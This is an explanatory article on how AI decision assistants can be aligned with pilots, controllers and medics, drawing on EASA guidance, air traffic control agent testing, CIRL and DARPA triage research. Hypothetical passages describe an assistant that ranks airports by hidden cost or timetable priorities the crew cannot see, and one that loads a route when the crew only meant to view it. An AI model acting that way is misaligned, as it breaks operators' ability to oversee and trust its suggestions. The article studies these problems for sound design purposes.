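# Goal alignment between AI assistants and human operators in safety-critical work

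## What it means for an assistant to share an operator's goals

In work where a mistake can kill, goal alignment means that an AI assistant's suggestions and actions serve the operator's legitimate goals, stay within the hard limits of the job and follow the operator's order of priority. The operator is the pilot, air traffic controller, clinician or other trained professional who does the work and answers for it. The assistant is an AI system that suggests courses of action to the operator and, in some designs, carries them out. Aviation documents often call a suggestion an advisory.

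An assistant's behaviour is shaped by the objective its designers gave it, the data it learned from and the rules that constrain it. Together these make some results more likely than others. An assistant does not have goals in the way a pilot does, so in practice, sharing an operator's goals means tending to produce the results the operator wants.

Prototypes of such assistants already exist. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes one called COMBI, which helps a two-pilot crew when bad weather closes both the destination and the back-up airport. Finding a suitable airport can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes, because they must weigh the remaining fuel, the runway, the airline's maintenance and handling contracts, and how easily passengers can travel on. COMBI takes under a minute to find up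 to three airports within reach. The crew can query the selection before they pick one.

### A diversion with three candidates

In a hypothetical case similar to COMBI's task, thunderstorms close an airliner's destination and its planned alternate. The crew must divert, and their assistant ranks three airports.

Airport A is the nearest. It has a long runway and calm weather, and the aircraft would land there with plenty of fuel, but the airline has no staff at A and the passengers would be stuck overnight. Airport B is farther away. The aircraft would land there with less fuel, but comfortably more than the required reserve, and in a gusty crosswind that is within the aircraft's limits. The airline has a handling agent at B, and onward flights leave early in the morning. Airport C is the airline's maintenance base and has the best connections, but the aircraft would have to use some of its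 fuel reserve to get there.

The captain would go to A. She wants to land early with fuel to spare, and accepts that the passengers will be unhappy.

### Five layers of alignment

An assistant and its operator can agree or disagree about five things: the outcome sought, the hard limits, the priorities, the method, and what each expects of the other.

The crew want to land safely tonight at an airport that can take the aircraft. Suppose the designers had instead built the assistant to protect the next morning's timetable. It might propose circling until the storm passes. On a night when landing at A would disrupt the timetable least, it might also rank A first. The crew would then get the suggestion they hoped for, but for a reason they do not share, and they could not tell this from the ranking alone.

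A hard limit is a condition that no suggestion may break, and the clearest one here is the fuel reserve. An assistant can have exactly the same goal as the crew and still rank C first if its software treats fuel below the reserve as just another drawback that good connections can outweigh. The crew would reject C immediately, but they are less likely to notice a breach they would have to look up, such as a taxiway too weak for the aircraft's weight.

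Priorities determine the choice among the options that the limits allow. A and B are both safe and legal, so an assistant that gives more weight than the captain does to handling contracts and onward flights will rank B first, even if it has all the facts right. Priorities can also change during a flight. If a passenger develops chest pains, the distance to a hospital becomes more important than almost everything else, and an assistant whose priorities matched the crew's ten minutes earlier may no longer match them.

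Even when everyone agrees on A, there is more than one way to reach it. For example, the assistant proposes flying through a gap between two storm cells, but the captain would take the longer route around the upwind side, as she always has. Strategic conformance is how closely an assistant's way of solving a problem matches the individual operator's. A mismatch may be harmless, or the assistant's way may be better, so a designer should not automatically want agreement on method, unlike agreement on the reserve.

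Expectations are the easiest layer to forget. Suppose the crew tap A to look at the details, believing that a tap only opens a page, but the assistant loads the route into the flight computer. The crew are then in trouble even though every other layer matches. The assistant's counterpart to an expectation is an assumption about the crew built into its calculations. If the arrival fuel shown for B is based on an immediate turn, and the crew first spend eight minutes talking to the airline, the figure is wrong by eight minutes' worth of fuel.

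### Accuracy, obedience and trust

People often take three other qualities for goal alignment, and each can be present without it.

An assistant can be accurate without sharing its operator's goals. For example, it might correctly forecast that a storm will clear the original destination in fifty minutes, and recommend waiting in the air to spare the airline a night of disruption. The crew, whose fuel margin is shrinking, want to land now. Better weather data would not help them, because the assistant is using the forecast to serve a different goal from theirs. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) gives a harsher military example: a targeting system may locate enemy vehicles and guide weapons into them capably and reliably, yet never take account of civilians nearby. If only strikes were counted, a system designed to show restraint would look less reliable. An assistant can also share the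 captain's priorities exactly and still be wrong because its wind reading is out of date.

An assistant that simply obeys fails in a different way. Suppose the captain, under pressure, reads a fuel figure in pounds as kilograms, concludes that C is within reach and orders the assistant to set course for it. If the assistant complies at once, it follows the instruction but puts the aircraft on course to break the fuel reserve limit, which the captain would never knowingly do. The assistant therefore has to serve the operator's legitimate goals and not simply her latest command. It should show the conflict between the order and the reserve before acting, rather than quietly fly to A, which would defy the crew's expectations at the worst moment.

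An operator's trust in an assistant can be sincere and still misplaced. A flight crew might use an assistant for a year and find it right every time. On most of those days, the nearest airport was also the cheapest and the best connected, so any sensible order of priorities would have produced the same ranking. Then one night the assistant ranks a cheaper airport above the nearest one because it gives cost more weight than the crew do. The year of good suggestions was evidence of the assistant's competence but almost no evidence of its priorities, since nothing that year had tested them.

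Wood distinguishes two kinds of trust, using terms from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. Performance trust concerns whether something is reliable and capable, and moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. Wood notes that people mostly judge machines on performance, and that the same drone may be trustworthy to an army unit and untrustworthy to peacekeepers because their missions differ. The crew's year of experience justified performance trust, but they relied on it to answer a question about mission.

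### What each level of automation demands

How much alignment an assistant needs depends on how much it does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorted AI systems into six levels in a 2024 concept paper, its early guidance for companies seeking approval for machine-learning products. The levels are based on authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other team member's approval.

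| Level | The system's part | Operator's authority | The diversion assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Supports gathering and analysing information | Full | Displays weather, fuel and runway data |
| 1B, assistance | Supports the decision | Full | Ranks A, B and C |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically, under the operator's direction | Full | Loads and flies the route to A once the crew choose it |
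| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Replans with the crew and takes over tasks as the workload shifts |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; a human can override it after an alert | Limited | Selects an airport and flies there while a remote operator stands by |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | Not applicable | Diverts with no human involved |

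The levels are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table. The EUROCONTROL paper rates COMBI as 2A/2B because the pilots and the system negotiate to some degree. Yet EASA states that a system that presents only a subset of the possible options still belongs at 1B. The paper describes a short list, a choice by the crew and some queries, so 1B seems the better fit, although EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. The classification matters because it helps determine which design objectives the maker must meet.

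At Level 1A, alignment depends mainly on what the display includes and leaves out. Even a list sorted by distance favours airport A. At Level 1B, the ranking depends on the outcome, the limits and the priorities. The crew can reject any bad suggestion they see, but that doesn't help if the airport they would have preferred ranked fourth and the list shows only three.

At Level 2A, cooperation, the system helps the operator accomplish his or her own goal and gives feedback on what it has decided or done. The designers fix the division of tasks in advance. EASA does not require the operator and the system to share an understanding of the situation at this level, and does not treat communication as a paramount capability. The goal is the operator's alone, so the assistant has nothing to negotiate. But because the assistant now acts, how it pursues the goal and what the operator expects it to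 do affect safety. One example is a prototype for airport control towers, which the EUROCONTROL paper places at 2A. It proposes an order for arriving and departing aircraft, and puts the change into effect if the controller does nothing for a short period. This is workable if the controller knows that doing nothing approves the change, but dangerous if he or she has forgotten.

Level 2B is collaboration, in which operator and system pursue a shared goal and can readjust their strategy and division of tasks in real time. In EASA's example, the goal is to manage the flight profile during a descent. The system controls the speed, while the pilot controls the attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. The set of tasks open to the system is fixed at both levels, but at 2B the operator and system can change who does which task as they work.

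This requires all five layers at once, and alignment that survives a change of plan. The agency's design objectives for collaboration reflect these requirements. The system should support a shared picture of the situation that reflects the operator's own and that the operator can have amended. It should identify a poor strategy, argue for a better one, and accept and act on the operator's decision if the operator rejects it. When time is critical, it should detect poor decision-making and alert the operator, which is what the captain with the misread fuel figure needed. Under a separate objective, explanations might include the goal behind an action and any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk. A crew who could see that B ranked first on cost would have found the mismatch in seconds.

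In the definition of 2B, the shared goal is "predefined". The operator and the system may renegotiate how to reach it and who does what, but the agency does not describe them renegotiating the goal itself.

At Level 3, there are few or no chances left to correct a misalignment. At Level 3A, a remote operator steps in after an alert, so alerts have to cover conflicts of priority as well as faults. A system that is working normally but flying to the wrong airport may raise no alert. At Level 3B, every layer has to be right before departure. The 2024 paper gave guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, but EASA (2026) has since published a draft that extends to Level 3. EASA's summary for a September 2026 conference also includes a Level 0 below the others, for software that processes information without direct contact with the operator or any link to a decision.

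### Conditions for joint work

The idea that a machine might do its part in a shared task is much older than these levels. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from how people coordinate with each other and asked what a machine would need to join in.

Their starting point is the Basic Compact, an agreement, usually tacit, to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. It requires "some degree of goal alignment", which typically means that somebody relaxes a short-term goal for the sake of a longer-term one. The longer-term goals need not be identical. The compact holds for relay runners, who share a goal, and for motorway drivers, who each want only their own safe journey. It therefore allows an assistant to consider the airline's interest in cost, provided cost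 gives way when the captain's safety margins are at stake. The parties also have to signal when they drop out, as a driver rushing someone to hospital does by turning on the emergency blinkers. An assistant that has lost its weather feed should make that obvious and stop ranking airports from old data.

The compact rests on three further conditions. Mutual predictability comes first in practice, since people can plan their own actions only if they can foresee what the others will do. Klein and colleagues noted the irony that the more a system adapts, the harder it is to predict, and this has become more pronounced since. An assistant that re-ranks the airports with every wind update is always current, but it may move B above A while the crew are halfway through briefing the approach to A.

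Directability is the capacity to assess and change what another party is doing as conditions and priorities change. If a passenger develops chest pains, the crew need a quick way to make the assistant take access to a hospital into account. If they can only accept or reject its suggestions, they may turn down one after another without being able to tell it why. Klein and colleagues point to adjustable policies, which are explicit bounds on a system's behaviour that people can alter while it runs without changing its code.

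Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share, and a shared screen does not guarantee it. At an Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large common display, but the brigade commander still telephoned one of his staff because the technology gave him no way of knowing whether that person had noticed. In the diversion, the crew could have information that the assistant lacks. They hear on the radio that a disabled aircraft is blocking A's runway, but the assistant receives no such message and keeps A at the top of the list. The crew may then start to doubt the assistant's priorities, when it is only missing that information.

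Goal negotiation, one of the paper's ten challenges, requires more than EASA's 2B does. The paper observed that planning software tends to take in a set of goals and return a complete plan. It called for agents to convey their current and potential goals so that people could contest them, particularly when the situation changes. The chest pains are such a change, because they alter the purpose of the diversion. According to the EUROCONTROL paper, as of 2025 no AI-based system in civil aviation could share tasks with pilots, negotiate, and change priorities on its own initiative.

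The authors wrote that no automation then in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into the compacts people make, and that future agents might at best take part as a young child or a novice does, literal-minded and poor at anticipating. Software that handles language fluently has since become common, so the point about literal-mindedness is dated. The broader conclusion still seems to apply in aviation. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) took these questions to a workshop of designers of digital assistants and concluded that current levels of automation are still insufficient for effective teaming.

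### Tool or teammate

Some researchers think it was always a mistake to describe people and AI systems as teams. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, quoted in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), wants designers to describe "powerful tool-like appliances" rather than autonomous teammates. He argues that the word "teammate" makes it unclear who is responsible and leads designers to imitate people when they could exploit what computers do differently. In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Sarkar (2023) points out that nobody speaks of a carpenter collaborating with a hammer, and also objects that the language of collaboration hides the human labour behind AI systems.

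Under a stricter version, a machine must meet the criteria for being a teammate. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reports the criteria that Groom and Nass set in 2007, which include sharing a common goal and mental models, putting the group's needs above one's own, and trusting one another. Groom and Nass held that machines could not qualify, chiefly because they lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness.

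In McCarthy's account, defenders of the word "teammate" reply that critics confuse two claims. Calling a machine a teammate means that it cooperates with humans on interdependent problems, not that it resembles a human teammate. Dogs, for example, work in search-and-rescue teams. The defenders also object that those who prefer the word "tool" argue from easy cases such as digital cameras and satellite navigation. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) adds that an AI teammate should not take control from the human, and that three decades of research on teamwork offer designers criteria they would otherwise lack. Wood extends the comparison with dogs by proposing that soldiers and doctors regard themselves as handlers of such systems, a role that clearly leaves responsibility with the human. A third group avoids both words and studies how well people and machines perform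 together. McCarthy cites an experiment on predicting chemical results in which chemists were right about 66% of the time, the machine about 72%, and the machine under the chemists' guidance about 76%.

Those who call the assistant a tool have the stronger argument about responsibility. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA paper by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues that itself uses the language of teams, explains that when one agent has authority to act and another answers for the result, the responsible agent takes on the extra job of monitoring. Calling the machine a colleague does not remove that job. But an assistant that ranks airports is unlike a hammer, because any ranking depends on a judgment about whether fuel matters more than onward flights. Someone has to check that judgment against the operator's, whether the assistant is called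 a tool or a colleague.

The choice of word may matter less than designers suppose, because operators will choose their own. McCarthy notes that people attribute a mind and intentions to software with little or no prompting. Crews who do this with their assistant are apt to assume that it cares about what they care about, and so not to examine its priorities until A and B diverge.

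## Stating the goals the assistant must serve

### Whose goals count

Before an assistant can serve an operator's legitimate goals, somebody has to decide which goals are legitimate, and other parties besides the operator have a stake in that decision. On the night of the diversion, the captain wants to land early with fuel to spare. The airline wants the aircraft and crew where tomorrow's timetable needs them, and wants to avoid paying for eighty hotel rooms. The regulator wants the fuel reserve intact. The passengers want to arrive unhurt and then get home, but nobody has asked them how long a delay they would accept to avoid a gusty landing.

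A designer who interviews only the people who use an assistant, such as pilots, will miss most of the goals of the people who oversee it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the people who do a task with an AI system from those who oversee it, and gives each group its own goals. In its radiology example, a clinician uses an AI tool to find bleeding in the brain, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's performance. The clinician is thinking about one patient, while the safety officer is looking for errors that may show up only across hundreds.

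When the parties disagree, a designer could defend this order:

1. The law and the safety rules fix the hard limits, and neither the operator nor the employer can loosen them through the assistant.
2. Within those limits, the safety of the people at risk outweighs convenience and cost.
3. The operator decides how to weigh whatever is left.
4. The employer's commercial interests enter through default settings that the operator can see and change.

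People who could die, and who have no say in the cockpit, should not lose out to people who stand to save money. The operator comes ahead of the employer because she can see things that nobody on the ground can, and she will have to answer for the result.

A serious objection to this order is that operators sometimes hold values they have no right to impose. *ALIGN* (2025) describes software that steers a language model's decisions towards chosen attributes. For medical triage, these include fairness, risk aversion and moral desert (roughly, what a patient deserves), and one demonstration uses a version set to high moral desert. If a medic blamed a drunk driver for a crash, an assistant that copied the medic's priorities might rank the driver behind a passenger with lesser injuries. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide which wounded soldier is treated first,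 so an army medic cannot legally act on this preference.

The airline can also object that it sees the whole network, while the captain sees only one flight. If she goes to A, the airline may have to cancel two morning departures for lack of an aircraft, stranding their passengers. Some of what looks like the employer's commercial interest is therefore the interest of other passengers. Hard limits also have exceptions, since a crew with a fire on board may be right to use reserve fuel.

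The designer can address these points by making the order of priority more precise. The operator's discretion should cover the trade-offs that her profession leaves open, not her personal sympathies. She should be told about the airline's wider concerns, such as "two morning departures depend on this aircraft", rather than have them weighted into the ranking without her knowledge. The designer should also write down when each hard limit stops applying.

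### Goals that nobody wrote down

After deciding whose goals count, developers still need to find out what those goals are. Rulebooks record limits fairly well, but experienced operators rarely spell out what good work looks like within them, because to them it is obvious. One way to find out is to watch operators work. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, took this approach for Project Bluebird, a British project that is developing AI agents to control air traffic. They observed controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held discussions, averaging an hour each, with 12 controllers and with college instructors.

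The controllers put safety first, which means keeping aircraft at least a set distance apart. Once safety is assured, they aim for orderliness and expeditiousness. Orderliness means giving pilots as few instructions as possible, which reduces work for both pilots and controllers. Expeditiousness means getting aircraft through the controller's block of airspace, or sector, as quickly as possible. These aims can conflict, since the quickest route may need several extra turns, and so more instructions. A designer who rewarded only short flight paths would leave out orderliness without noticing. Controllers are also expected to deliver aircraft to the next sector at the heading and level agreed beforehand with the controller there, and failing to do so counts as "bad" controlling.

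Workarounds are especially informative because they show where a tool's goals differ from its users'. The controllers' software warns of possible conflicts between aircraft. One controller said that when they wanted an aircraft to climb, the tool would flag many potential conflicts, at least half of them not real, so the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another, who thought a tool was right 90% of the time, had learned where to be careful with the rest.

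If controllers dismiss half of the alerts, training an assistant to suppress alerts of that kind could be a mistake. A controller may dismiss an alert because the conflict is imaginary, or because it is real and he or she has already planned a turn that will resolve it. The log looks the same in both cases. A dismissal might even be a bad habit that has not yet caused an incident. Designers can use the workaround to decide what to ask controllers about, but they need the controllers' reasons to learn what the goal is.

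Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, provided controllers know its weak spots. The study is small, and its quotations show that these practices exist but not how common they are. It also found that watches (teams that share a shift pattern) differ in how they use the same equipment, so a designer imitating individual controllers would face disagreements even within one operations room.

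### Turning a profession's standards into a test

Project Bluebird has also started from the goals that the air traffic control profession did write down. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the training course for new controllers at NATS, a British air traffic control provider, into an exam for AI agents.

Human trainees spend five months on the Basic course and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises, set in an invented sector called Medway. Instructors grade them on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors, which includes attitude and resilience after a mistake. UK regulations determine what the course must teach. An internal NATS document breaks these requirements into objectives, and the researchers took the 39 that an instructor can assess by watching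 someone work. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors decided which behaviours a machine should have to show.

An agent then controls traffic in three half-hour simulations, using exercises that its developers did not have for practice. An instructor watches each run and writes a report, grading every competency from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor reads the reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error is unlikely to fail an agent, but a pattern of errors may.

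This works only if instructors broadly agree on what they see. In the study, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by machines. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. That is far better than chance, and they were about as consistent on machines as on people. Two panels could still disagree about a borderline agent, so the written reasons are important.

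The test was run on two prototypes, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts and from training materials. Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths by repeatedly adjusting its plans. The test was run again on Hawk after its developers revised the prototype.

| Agent and test date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
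| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Both agents lost marks for safety even though their aircraft never came too close together. On the Basic course, aircraft must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and according to the assessor's comments, both agents met this rule. An automatic score based on it would have given them full marks. The instructors applied a stricter standard, which the course calls ensuring separation and which requires aircraft to remain safely apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. For example, if one aircraft has to climb towards another, the controller clears it only to a level 1,000 feet below the other. Falcon's plans several times depended on predictions being correct. Hawk's assessor counted one unsafe clearance and six failures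 to ensure separation.

The other grades reflect how the developers had stated the goals. Falcon treats the agreed exit level as a constraint that any plan must meet, and its coordination was graded satisfactory. It had no comparable rule for orderly, repeatable control, so it tended to choose highly optimised paths that instructors did not recognise as good technique. Hawk's developers learned what to change from the written comments, which they could not have done from a score alone. They revised its logic to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and its planning grade rose.

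The researchers left human factors and nearly all communication out of scope. The agents send instructions through a software interface rather than by voice, and they don't negotiate with neighbouring sectors because the simulator fixes those agreements in advance. These simplifications are reasonable for testing whether software can control traffic by itself. But an assistant that shares a sector with a human controller would depend heavily on these skills, and passing the test would be little evidence that it has them.

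One planning objective requires tasks to be in "an appropriate order of priorities". An instructor can recognise such an order on sight, but someone has to define it explicitly for software.

### The diversion in numbers

For the diversion, spelling it out begins with two goals: little extra flying time and few stranded passengers. Airport A costs 10 extra minutes and strands 80 passengers. Airport B costs 25 extra minutes and strands 20. Airport C would break the fuel reserve, so the assistant removes it before scoring anything. For the others it calculates

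cost = extra minutes + w × stranded passengers

and puts the lower cost first. The weight w is the number of minutes of extra flying that it is worth spending to spare one passenger a night at the wrong airport.

| w | Cost of A | Cost of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 25 + 2 = 27 | A |
| 0.25 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 25 + 5 = 30 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 25 + 10 = 35 | B |

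The ranking flips at w = 0.25 because B takes 15 minutes longer but spares 60 passengers, and 15 divided by 60 is 0.25. The facts about the two airports are the same in all three rows. A captain who sets w to 0.1 and an airline that sets it to 0.5 would want opposite answers, and both would be using the formula correctly.

A designer can estimate w by giving experienced crews a series of choices and finding where their answers change. No pilot could state her w directly, but she could probably say whether she would fly another 15 minutes tonight to spare 60 people a night in a terminal, which asks about the same trade-off. The assistant can also show the crew that its ranking depends on this trade-off, which matters most when the two costs are close.

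C shows why a hard limit should not be just another term in the sum. Suppose C takes 30 extra minutes and strands nobody. Without the limit, its total would be 30 whatever the value of w, and it would beat B at w = 0.5. The designer could add a 20-minute penalty for breaking the reserve, which would raise C's total to 50. But if an airline set w to 2, B's total would rise to 65 and C would rank first again. A large enough weight on stranded passengers can outweigh any fixed penalty.

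The formula also has no term for wind, and the captain prefers A partly because the wind there is calm. If the assistant infers her w from her choice, it will conclude that she cares little about stranded passengers, when in fact she dislikes the crosswind at B. The formula also makes stranding 80 people exactly four times as bad as stranding 20, but it may be much worse than that if the town near A has only 30 hotel rooms.

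### When the machine does not know what the person wants

Instead of fixing w in advance, a designer can build an assistant that treats it as unknown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a mathematical form. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning watches a person act, assumes that the actions are close to the best available, and works out what the person must be trying to achieve. The cooperative version makes the learning a game between a person and a machine, which goes as follows:

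1. Chance draws a starting situation and a value of θ, which describes what the person wants. The person knows θ. The machine knows only how likely each possible value is.
2. The person and the machine each act, and each observes the other's action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, the actions and θ.
4. The situation changes and they act again.

The machine and the person receive the same reward, so the machine does better by learning θ and the person does better by teaching θ to the machine. Neither needs a separate instruction to do so. The machine also does not adopt the person's desires as its own, just as someone who watches a colleague make coffee every morning can learn to bring them coffee without wanting any.

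The paper's worked example involves paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The machine then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples when θ is below one third, one of each when it is in the middle third, and two paperclips when it is above that. If she makes two staples, θ must be between 0 and one third, and the machine's best estimate is the average, one sixth. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the machine makes 90 staples.

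Doing the job as well as possible can be a poor way to teach it. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each item is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, a machine that expects expert behaviour will make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the machine's. When both play their best strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a pure expert would do so only at exactly 0.5.

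Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, using software to play the person. The machine learned the preferences better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones. It also learned best when it assumed the person was good at the task but not perfect. For safety-critical work, this suggests collecting examples in a simulator, where a captain can fly a slightly worse diversion because it is instructive, which she should not do with passengers on board.

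In the diversion example, the assistant might start by treating every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the captain chooses A, it can rule out values above 0.25 and estimate her w at 0.125. Later corrections can refine that estimate.

The method assumes that the captain knows what she wants and that her preferences stay fixed while the machine learns. A captain who is still making up her mind violates this assumption. A passenger's chest pains need not, as long as the designers included medical emergencies among the possible situations, because they change the situation and not her preferences. Her true preferences must also be among the possibilities built into the machine, and they are not if she worries about crosswind and those possibilities cover only minutes and passengers. The game has one human player, so it cannot determine whether the captain's w or the airline's should prevail.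 The paper suggests extending the game to groups whose members have competing objectives, but does not attempt it.

The paper compares this with the economics of employment, where firms struggle to write incentives for employees who have desires of their own. It argues that a machine has no such desires, so misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, and designers could program the right reward if they could describe it. This seems too optimistic for an assistant that an airline buys and a pilot uses, because the airline may know what the pilot wants and still prefer a different w.

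### When the person mispredicts the machine

An operator who knows what she wants can still ask for the wrong thing if she is mistaken about what the machine will do with the request. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) start from this kind of error in *Expectation Alignment*. In their example, a machine can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the machine cannot act again after reaching either. The supervisor wants the safe state but confuses the two switches, so she rewards the machine for pressing the one that leads to the unsafe state.

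The formal account has two versions of the task: the task as the person believes it to be, and the task as it really is for the machine. An expectation is a set of states together with a limit on how often the machine should visit them. "Never enter state s" becomes ⟨{s}, =, 0⟩, meaning that the frequency of visits must equal zero, and "reach state g" becomes ⟨{g}, >, 0⟩. The definitions build on these:

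- A reward is human-sufficient if every plan the person thinks the machine might choose would meet all her expectations in the task as she believes it to be.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if some plan that is optimal in the real task breaks at least one expectation.
- A plan is expectation-aligned if it meets all her expectations in the real task.

The central theorem is that there may be no reward that the person would accept and that also works in reality. When the switches are reversed, any reward that makes the machine press the correct switch will look wrong to the supervisor. The paper concludes that it can be a mistake to search for the one true reward in a person's head, and that the machine should try to recover the person's expectations instead.

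The proof depends on the example's rewards being attached to actions. Since the machine cannot act once it reaches an end state, the supervisor can reward only the pressing of a switch. If she could reward arrival in the safe state, her confusion would do no harm, because the machine would press whichever switch leads there. A simpler practical lesson is therefore also that it is better, where possible, to state the result wanted than the action expected to produce it.

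That does not solve the whole problem, because people leave out things they believe cannot happen. Suppose the crew ask the assistant for the fewest extra minutes, thinking it can choose only from the airline's approved airports. Its database also includes a military airfield that is closer than A. The crew never ruled the airfield out because they did not know it was an option.

Mechergui and Sreedharan offer a procedure for such cases. The software uses the stated reward and the person's beliefs about the task to work out which plans she would consider best. It lists the states that appear in none of those plans as ones she might want to avoid, and the states that appear in all of them as ones she might want to reach. It then looks for a plan in the real task that avoids every state on the first list and reaches every state on the second. If it finds one, it goes ahead without asking her.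 If not, it asks her about the states that prevent such a plan, updates its lists and tries again. In the diversion, the military airfield would go on the first list, and as A is still available, the assistant would propose A without asking the crew.

The procedure was tested on five kinds of small grid world, in which a simulated user had slightly wrong beliefs about things like obstacles or doors. It needed between about 1 and 14 questions on average, depending on the grid, and the slowest setting took less than four minutes on average. By design, it never chose a plan that broke an expectation. The comparison was a simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the stated reward as a clue to a true one. That version ran in under a second but could not ask questions, and it broke between about one and six expectations per problem.

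These are toy problems, and expectation alignment's guarantee holds only under certain conditions. The software must already have a record of what the operator believes about it, including any false beliefs, as it did in the experiments. The operator must be able to work out the best plan for the world as she imagines it, and she must answer questions truthfully and accurately. Four minutes is also a long time in a cockpit. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning depends instead on the operator's choices revealing her preferences. Operators' beliefs may be easier to obtain in aviation, because instructors can test what crews think the assistant will do.

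### Matching triage decisions to a chosen medic

The largest attempt to measure operators' priorities and build them into an assistant is the In the Moment programme, which DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, announced. The programme focuses on decisions on which trusted experts disagree. Conventional testing does not work for these decisions because there is no right answer to compare with the AI system's. In battlefield triage, for example, one experienced medic may treat several moderately wounded soldiers while another goes straight to the worst case.

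Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe how one team in the programme measured such differences. A medic answers a series of short scenarios, each designed to bring out one attribute. A typical scenario has two casualties and five possible courses of action. The main attributes were volume of life, the priority a medic gives to saving as many people as possible, and quality of life, the priority given to patients likely to recover good function. The researchers turn each medic's scored answers into a probability distribution, which shows both where the answers centre and how much they vary. They first tried using a single number for each medic, but most alignment scores then fell between 0.3 and 0.5, even for AI systems built to match perfectly.

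The AI system answers scenarios too, and the alignment score measures how close its distribution is to the medic's. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q, this takes their average, M = (P + Q)/2, and calculates

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. In bits, the result is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. To take a simplified case, suppose a medic favours the more survivable casualty 80% of the time. An AI system that does so 50% of the time has a divergence of about 0.07 from the medic, and one that does so 20% of the time has a divergence of about 0.28. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, presents such a score as a way to establish appropriate trust in a system.

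Researchers needed several attempts to find evidence that people trust a better-matched system. In a trial with 32 medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, the alignment score did not significantly predict trust. Cohn and colleagues attributed this partly to having only about 12 scenarios per attribute, when their early analysis had called for 30 to 50. In a later study with clearer scenarios, alignment predicted trust for volume of life but not for quality of life. After the team rescored the answers against a larger reference group, it predicted trust for both. Because they devised the new scoring after seeing the disappointing result, the finding for quality of life needs to be tested again.

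The programme's evaluation team has since reported stronger results. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, studied 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics, and measured four attributes:

- merit focus, or how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation
- affiliation focus, or how far a medic favours patients from his or her own unit
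- personal safety, or how far a medic puts his or her own safety first when there is danger
- search or stay, or how far a medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found

The aligned AI systems matched their human targets better than unaligned ones on all four. Participants saw decisions by well-matched, badly matched and baseline systems and rated their trust in each. Closer alignment correlated with higher trust, at 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time.

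These two results are more consistent than they look. A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings, so most of a medic's trust in a system depends on other factors. But a slight preference can still settle a forced choice between two options. Neither result shows that alignment would improve patient outcomes, because medics would prefer to delegate to a system that decides as they do even if they had bad habits.

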